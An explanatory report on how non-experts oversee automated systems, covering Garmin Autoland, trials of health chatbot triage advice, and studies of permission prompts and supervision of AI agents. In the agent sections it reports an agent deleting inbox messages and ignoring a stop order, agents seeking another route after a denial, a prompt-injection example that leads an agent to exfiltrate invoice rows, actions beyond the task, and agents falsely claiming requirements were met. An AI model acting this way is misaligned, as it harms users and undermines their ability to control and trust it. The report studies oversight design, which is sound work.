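On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, near Denver. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first start-to-finish use in a real emergency, according to King Air Magazine. The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, on a repositioning flight with two pilots and no passengers, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025).

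The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. Chris Townsend, the chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said Autoland came on by itself after the cabin altitude passed safe levels, FLYING's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* reports. (Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin.) The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, and nobody was hurt.

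Some accounts of the event appear to conflict. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* attributes the landing to a choice by the crew, while Townsend said the system had activated on its own. Both can be true, since the operator told CBS Colorado that the pilots had let the system keep control. They did not start it but chose not to override it. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes a statement from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, that does not settle the matter. The statement said only that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system "was activated".

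The landing is good evidence that Autoland can start itself and land an aircraft in a real emergency, although a single success can't show how often it would fail. It did not test an untrained passenger, because no passenger was aboard, nobody needed to press the button, and two trained pilots were awake in the cockpit.

It also exposed a weakness in how the system interprets a pilot's silence. The aircraft's automated radio messages reported that the crew was incapacitated, but the operator says neither pilot was. A phone makes the same kind of mistake when it reports that a skier has been in a severe crash and isn't responding. In Colorado the error probably did little harm, because controllers would have cleared the way for any aircraft in trouble. It could matter more if a controller withheld an instruction because they believed nobody could follow it.

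A fair test of the passenger's role would put people with no flying experience in a simulator, have the pilot slump over without warning, and measure how many press the button and how soon. In one AED experiment, most of the volunteers who failed had never switched the device on. If passengers behave similarly, most failures will happen before Autoland activates.

### Two defaults compared

| | Crash Detection on an iPhone | Autoland |
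|---|---|---|
| If the user does nothing | The phone calls for help after about 40 seconds | The aircraft lands, if it has detected that the pilot isn't responding |
| Reversibility | The owner can dismiss the alert, or tell the dispatcher that all is well | A pilot can take back control in flight |
| Cost of a false start | Staff time, and sometimes a search or an emergency drive | An unplanned landing, disrupted air traffic and a blocked runway |
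| Who bears most of that cost | Emergency services and other callers | The people aboard, the operator and other air traffic |
| Cost of failing to act | Usually small, because someone else calls; occasionally a death | Probably the death of everyone aboard |

The case for acting when nobody responds is stronger in an aircraft than on a ski slope, even though a false activation is far more serious in the air. An alert pilot is much more likely to notice the aircraft turning and descending by itself than a skier is to notice a phone alert. The pilot also bears the consequences of a mistaken landing, and so has a reason to prevent one. Even an unnecessary landing can cause fairly little disruption. The King Air flew on to Oklahoma City the next day, according to AIN.

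In the cockpit, the more dangerous mistake is cancelling a landing that the people aboard need. A dazed driver who dismisses the phone's alert can still call for help a minute later, as can any passerby, but a passenger who switches off Autoland has to notice the mistake and restart the system while nobody is flying the aircraft.

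## Health chatbots: laypeople deciding how urgent an illness is

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has a harder task than a passenger who starts Autoland. The passenger doesn't have to judge how well the aircraft flies, but the chatbot only gives advice, so the person asking still has to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor and calling an ambulance, a decision known as triage. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, cites a 2026 survey by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

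### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that provides the most detailed evidence on how laypeople judge the urgency of an illness with a chatbot's help. The preprint came out in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026. The data are from August to October 2024, so the study tested older chatbots.

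Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

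The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model alone: chose the right level of care | Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

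The widely quoted gap between the models' 95% and their users' 34.5% somewhat exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing the level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. It also matters more to patients, who can go to hospital without knowing the name of their disease. The models averaged 56.3% on this measure, and their users scored at least 12 percentage points lower, rather than 60. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users could have been due to chance.

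This is still a poor result for the chatbots, since their users could have done as well with a search engine. The users may not have noticed, because people in the GPT-4o group were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. In the AED experiments too, users' ratings of a device were a poor guide to how well they had used it.

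### Where the right answer got lost

The last column of the table shows that much of the loss happened before participants had any advice to judge. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later. One participant playing a patient with gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

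Laypeople leave out important details because they don't know which ones matter. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages that both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model. A doctor would have asked the first participant whether the headache came on suddenly.

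The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had given the right answer. Even when a relevant condition had come up in the conversation, at most about half of the participants included one in their final answer. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, so their own judgement added very little compared with picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

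Some of them relied on the chatbot's manner. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether its advice is right, according to *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). When researchers asked chatbots to rate their confidence in their triage advice, the chatbots gave high ratings 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that they classed as less urgent.

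In other conversations, the participant noticed that the chatbot had misunderstood and corrected it. In one about kidney stone pain, the user reached the right conclusion after Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms. People can correct a chatbot's mistakes about what they said or felt because they know this firsthand, but they are much less able to correct its medical errors.

The trial leaves out the fear and pain of a real illness. Participants earned £2.25 and had nothing at stake. A real patient might try harder and would know where the pain was without reading about it, but might also think less clearly. The results also don't show how people would do with the models of late 2026. Simulated patients would make it cheap to test each new model, but they were not a good substitute for the participants here. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations,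 and its scores for each scenario were unrelated to those of the human participants.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. According to Medical Economics, patients can sync their medical records with the tool and ask questions about their care. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the version available from 9 to 11 January, which ran on gpt-5-mini thinking.

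The team wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's opinion. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it chose a less urgent option than the doctors had, an error called under-triage. In all 33, it chose seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

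Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses. The chatbot under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. In an additional test, it under-triaged none of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery. The chatbot therefore recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble with patients who were still fairly stable but getting worse. In one asthma case, it noted an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

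The chatbot also recommended more care than necessary, usually an appointment, in 65% of responses to cases that needed only rest at home. It never recommended the emergency department for these cases.

In borderline cases, where the doctors considered two levels of care acceptable, remarks from friends and family affected the advice. Including a comment that played down the illness, such as "my friend said it's nothing serious", or one that raised a false alarm increased the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed advice was still medically acceptable. But people who ask a chatbot about an illness will often have heard such an opinion already, and may not realise that mentioning it can change the answer.

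The tool's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was less reliable. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. Only four of the 14 descriptions of suicidal patients ever triggered the banner.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's approach to testing ChatGPT was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations with the chatbot don't usually unfold that way. The objection has some force because the test allowed only one message and one answer, and the chatbot could not ask questions. However, the messages contained more precise information than most patients would give. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users, who leave things out, would get worse advice.

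### The same cases with newer models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the Mount Sinai cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and compared single-letter answers with answers in ordinary prose. How often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases depended heavily on the format.

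| | Answer as one letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The errors behind the 50% are milder than those behind the similar Mount Sinai result. In all of these prose answers, the model told the patient to see someone the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of these answers without knowing their scores considered the advice safe, and also doubted that the asthma case was an emergency.

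The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. The retest can't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because it tested the models directly rather than the product, and four cases are too few to establish any rate.

In 60% of the retest's prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading or whether chest tightness returned within four hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that triage normally works this way, since clinicians also ask for more information and then revise their advice. In a real conversation, the patient could report the reading and get a firmer answer. But a one-time operator who closes the app after the first answer has to monitor the illness and apply the rule alone. Someone who has had diabetes for years can probably do that. The parent of a child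 with undiagnosed diabetes is unlikely to own a ketone meter, and depends on noticing the instruction about what to do without one.

More recent models also miss emergencies, at rates that vary by model. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). These figures aren't comparable with the Mount Sinai ones because the cases differ.

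### Wrong answers and unused right answers

A chatbot can fail a patient by giving wrong advice or by giving right advice that the patient doesn't use. Tests that leave out the patient measure only the first kind of failure, which better medical knowledge would reduce. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models alone chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time. They were wrong only about 5% of the time when naming the condition, so almost all of the lost accuracy on that task came from the exchange between the person and the chatbot.

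If a patient reports only half their symptoms, a model may give a wrong answer however good its medical knowledge is, unless it asks for the rest. Newer models might be better at asking and give clearer explanations, but only trials with people can show whether patients then make better decisions.

An earlier trial found no benefit from a chatbot even though the researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave any out. In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked 600 laypeople in Germany whether a case written by a real patient called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025). Participants then saw advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks a series of questions about symptoms, and could change their answer.

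Correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%). Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in earlier tests, so participants would have gained about 17 points if they had always followed it, rather than the 11 they did gain. Laypeople can evidently use good advice without being able to check it. In separate interviews with 24 people, some said too much information had overwhelmed them, which suggests why a long chatbot answer might help less than a short result.

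### Designs that ask less of the user

If novices can't tell which symptoms matter, the system can ask about them, as emergency call-takers do with a short script. A chatbot can do the same, but its questions have to stand out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot developed at Google that asks for details about a person's health problem. In an early round of interviews, only one of ten people directly answered its questions, partly because the questions were buried in long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The team then put the questions in a separate column next to the answer.

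In a randomised comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this version and an ordinary chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the one that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and answered its questions much more often. They had no clear preference for which to use next time. The study measured people's opinions of the chatbots, and the experience with GPT-4o shows that people can think well of a chatbot that hasn't improved their decisions.

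A fixed set of questions is easier to test than an open conversation, but it does not guarantee quality. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom apps gave the right advice in 11.5% to 90% of cases. Language models ranged from 57.8% to 76%, and laypeople on their own from 47.3% to 62.4%. A bad app would make most people's decisions worse. The gain with Ada shows that a good app can improve them, although that trial did not test whether patients answer the app's questions correctly.

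Some evidence comes from actual patients. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of the care patients sought after using an AI symptom assessment. Patients were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately.

An app can also use the answers to fixed questions to determine when to end an assessment. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. The models received each patient's basic details, main complaints, risk factors and answers to questions about warning signs. With a 5% margin of error, the best model could classify about half of users as having or not having an emergency. An app could immediately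 send those with an emergency for help and continue questioning the users the model couldn't classify. Bontrup recommends using such models to shorten assessments rather than replace existing triage software.

Once a system has identified an emergency, it can give a single instruction, such as "call an ambulance now", without listing possible causes. *CARE-Bench* warns that answers mixing self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions can make people think an illness is more or less urgent than it is. ChatGPT Health already recognised textbook emergencies, so in those cases a single instruction would help mainly because the patient would not have to find it in a long reply.

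The evidence is mixed on whether short answers are also more accurate. Across all 60 Mount Sinai cases in the patients' wording, the models in the retest chose an acceptable level of care 84.4% of the time when they answered with one letter and 78.7% when they answered in prose. But in an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues created, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers and in none of the 25 one-letter answers. Two other models showed a similar pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A company that restricts its chatbot to one instruction would have to check that the restriction doesn't make the advice worse.

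None of these experiments tested whether frightened people are more likely to call for help after a single instruction than after a normal chatbot answer. The telephone CPR studies suggest that direct wording gets people to act, but those callers were talking to a human. A system that tells too many people to call an ambulance would burden emergency services, as crash alerts from ski slopes did.

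Another design has a doctor supervise the chatbot. In a clinic study described in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and corrected or added to as many as six of them. This leaves the judgement to someone qualified to make it, but it isn't practical for millions of people asking questions at home.

OpenAI has introduced a more limited version for people at risk of harming themselves, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The optional feature, released from 7 May 2026, lets an adult choose in advance a friend, relative or carer, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case.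 If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in with the user. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

The user makes the important decision while calm, and doesn't have to recognise the crisis or approve the message during it. Human review should also prevent many false alarms of the kind Crash Detection produced, and OpenAI, rather than a public emergency service, pays for that review. However, the feature doesn't help people who never set it up, and an hour's wait is too long for someone in immediate danger. ChatGPT still directs such users to helplines and emergency services.

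It also depends on detecting the crisis. The crisis banner that Ramaswamy and colleagues found erratic in January was a different feature, but it had to recognise the same kind of danger. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many crises the new system detects or whether the alerts help.

The contact may also be a one-time operator. To protect the user's privacy, the message leaves out what they wrote and mentions only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. It links to expert guidance, but a friend who has never dealt with such a crisis would have to read and apply it right away.

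## AI agents that ask permission: what ordinary users catch

An AI agent carries out its own decisions, whereas a chatbot's advice about a fever has no effect until somebody follows it. An approval prompt can therefore be the user's last chance to prevent an agent's mistake.

Telling an agent to ask first does not ensure that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts that a safety researcher at Meta instructed an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Permission prompts are reliable only if software between the agent and its tools holds each action until the user answers. Even then, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another way when a user denies a request, so the user may soon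 face a different command with the same effect.

### What the prompt leaves out

To answer a permission prompt well, users have to know what they originally allowed, what the agent is about to do, and how the agent's earlier steps connect the two. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that an ordinary prompt only partly describes the coming action and leaves out both the original permission and how the earlier steps connect it to that action.

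In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. A few steps later, the agent asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

That request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The user should still refuse, because the file contains the data they said must not leave. To see this, they would have to remember their restriction and know that the agent had copied the rows into this file. Opening the attachment would show them the rows, but the prompt gives them no reason to open it.

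Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when it is visible only in combination with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

A prompt can also hide the effect of a single step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users switch prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Since people write such reports after something has gone wrong, the counts can't show how often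 prompts fail.

Plain language would help with the python command, but users may still not know what a task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. Some requests included data the task did not need, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen. Participants shared this unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it did not.

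Participants were more careful with data that sounded private. They withheld a Social Security number about 46% of the time even though the task required it, but shared the name of an online workspace 89% of the time when the task didn't need it. Nobody's real data were at stake, and the researchers decided what counted as necessary. Still, the pattern suggests that people judge a request by how sensitive the item sounds, because they can't tell what the agent needs.

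### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan tested approval prompts written in everyday words on the people most like one-time operators. The 113 participants were American adults who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day, in which it organized their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task the user had given it.

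Yan compared three designs:

- In the first design, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, a language model checked each action against the task. It let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. This group had 44 people.
- In the third, 35 people began by writing a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The assistant could do it automatically, ask first, or never do it. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

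| | Asked about everything | Model checked first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The top row gives the catch rate, the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the reviewer blocks. People who had to approve every action let through two in five cases of overreach. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were not clicking at random. Their wrong-rejection rate, the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer blocks, was about 6%.

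The model's check should have made the decision much easier. Seven of the ten actions it referred to users were overreach, compared with seven of the 18 prompts shown to people asked about everything. A user who denied all ten would have blocked all the overreach and lost three legitimate actions: binning a promotional email, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking the ride to the airport. Participants instead approved 46.1% of the overreach. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for people asked about everything, but their catch rate was no better.

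Yan had told this group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. But the prompt only described the action, in the same words as in the other designs, and did not explain that the action went beyond the task. As with the health chatbots, the model was right but the user did not benefit. The model's perfect score on seven scripted cases doesn't show how it would perform in general, but in this experiment every failure came after the model had referred the action to a person.

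The approvals varied by action:

| Overreach action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after a model's check | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
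| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, which many travellers would welcome. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, whether or not the user would like it, so some approvals may not be mistakes. Excluding the airport call, the catch rate for people asked about everything rises to 68%. They approved the permanent deletion exactly as often as the $12 insurance, so irreversibility made no visible difference.

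Personal taste is unlikely to explain all the approvals. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions, such as whether the assistant should read private messages without being asked. People in the standing-rules group later received 56 prompts about kinds of overreach for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

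### Why standing rules blocked the least

Writing rules in advance didn't spare untrained users from difficult decisions in the moment here, because they mostly put those decisions off. The 35 people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

Of this group's 245 cases of overreach, 199 went back to the user under "ask" rules, and users approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. The remaining 31 were stopped by "never" rules, which are hard blocks that the user cannot override at that moment. A person had therefore approved nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

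It is unclear why people who had written rules approved so much. The more cautious ones may have used "never", leaving permissive people to answer a larger share of the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead even counting what "never" rules blocked, compared with 40% for people asked about everything. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

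Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. The result was similar among the 94 participants from the first round of recruitment. The gap between standing rules and the model's check is less certain because it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for someone who couldn't foresee the requests. In the private-information category, both actions turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, but only ten of 35 people chose it. For spending money, "never" would have stopped the lounge pass and the insurance but also the ride to the airport. A good rule would have to be narrower, such as a price limit or a named recipient, and a first-time user has little basis for choosing one.

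A hard block also depends on software correctly identifying what the rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 agent tools by what they do. If a user had banned a type of action, the model would have missed 14% of the tools the ban should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should not have. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

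People in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. As with the AEDs, users' ratings did not show which design worked best.

Yan suggests showing users how often an "ask" rule would interrupt them, and offering narrower rules based on their past decisions. For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown after which the agent proceeds unless the user cancels. As with Crash Detection, the agent would act instead of waiting if the user didn't respond, and a user who was looking elsewhere could miss the chance to cancel. The study tested none of these ideas.

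The simulated day involved no real money or messages, and nothing in it was urgent. People might check prompts more carefully if their own bank account were involved, and less carefully if they were in a hurry. The test was also easy in some ways, because participants only had to supervise, they saw at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach.

Real users see many more prompts, most of them harmless. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Anthropic introduced automatic review in its coding agent partly to reduce approval fatigue. But fatigue can't explain much of Yan's result, because participants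 made their mistakes within a few minutes.

### Showing more of the evidence

If prompts fail because they hide consequences, a fuller prompt should help. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one version and made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half the requests were legitimate and half violated the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
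|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version of the prompt quotes the user's instruction to send totals only and lists the file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, it shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind this statement. The prompt does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

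Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, and 39 when they had the details, instructions and log.

The number fell to 29 when those facts were organised around the consequence, but this change may have made no difference to safety. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising the facts this way probably saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

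The fullest prompt also led people to reject more legitimate requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% with the short description. They took twice as long to decide and rated the work as much more demanding. Spending half a minute on each decision is realistic for a few important actions, but not for hundreds of prompts a day. Whether the fullest prompt is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are, and in real use they should be far rarer than one in two.

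People approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the relevant facts in front of them. They approved seven of 40 local violations, where the problem was visible in the request itself. They also approved seven of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as with the log. One sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

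The volunteers saw only correct summaries. Hossain and colleagues recognise that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they recommend testing whether users notice false ones. In a separate test without people, the software that would supply the summaries detected 107 of 120 violations.

The same software could also block actions without asking anyone. When it stopped everything it flagged or could not assess, one agent carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 runs under attack, down from 52. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. These cases were different from those the volunteers judged, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But software with enough information to write an accurate warning can often use it to block the action.

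When the record of the agent's steps was incomplete, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%, because the software blocked everything it couldn't assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to the user with an explanation of what is missing. This would limit how many decisions the user has to make, although a user who has no more information than the software could only guess.

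### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some agents let the user watch them work and step in at any time, instead of asking for a series of confirmations. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing.

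The 22 participants each did 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each of which contained one trick. They did eight by themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator and could pause it or skip the rest to show that they disagreed.

On average across the 16 tricks, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised the agent. They did better as supervisors on ten tricks, the same on four and worse on two. Only about ten people faced each trick in each condition, so the figures for individual tricks are rough.

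Much of the gain may be due to Operator rather than its supervisors. When Tang and colleagues tested the agent without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs succeeded at least 91% of the time on the first 11. On the other five, they succeeded 54% of the time on average, which was still better than the 33% people managed alone. The worst result was 25%, on a site that made an optional registration look compulsory.

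Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognising it. They stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. A novice can follow the rule of stopping when something looks odd, but it will also interrupt legitimate work. The experiment could not measure how often, because every task included a trick.

Watching the agent also made people notice less of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One participant explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missing something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

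People rarely notice when an attacker has turned their AI agent against them. In a 303-participant experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of those given just a basic notice about risks perceived anything wrong.

### Checking finished work

A user can also let the agent finish and then check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All had some experience with agents, so they were better prepared than most consumers.

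In one task from the first experiment, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and they did not get the right answer either.

The researchers then compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the steps encouraged this reasoning, and participants caught only 39% of wrong answers with it, compared with 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty.

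For the last experiment, the researchers built an interface around that list and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But across all answers, participants judged 77.1% correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

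Confidence rose the most when people accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 before to 4.8 with the new interface. The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, so the tick gave users nothing to check the claim against. Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their prompts from an independent record of the agent's actions. People who saw those facts organised by consequence judged their own accuracy slightly better than people who saw the log. The tasks in the two studies differ too much to prove that the source of the evidence made the difference.

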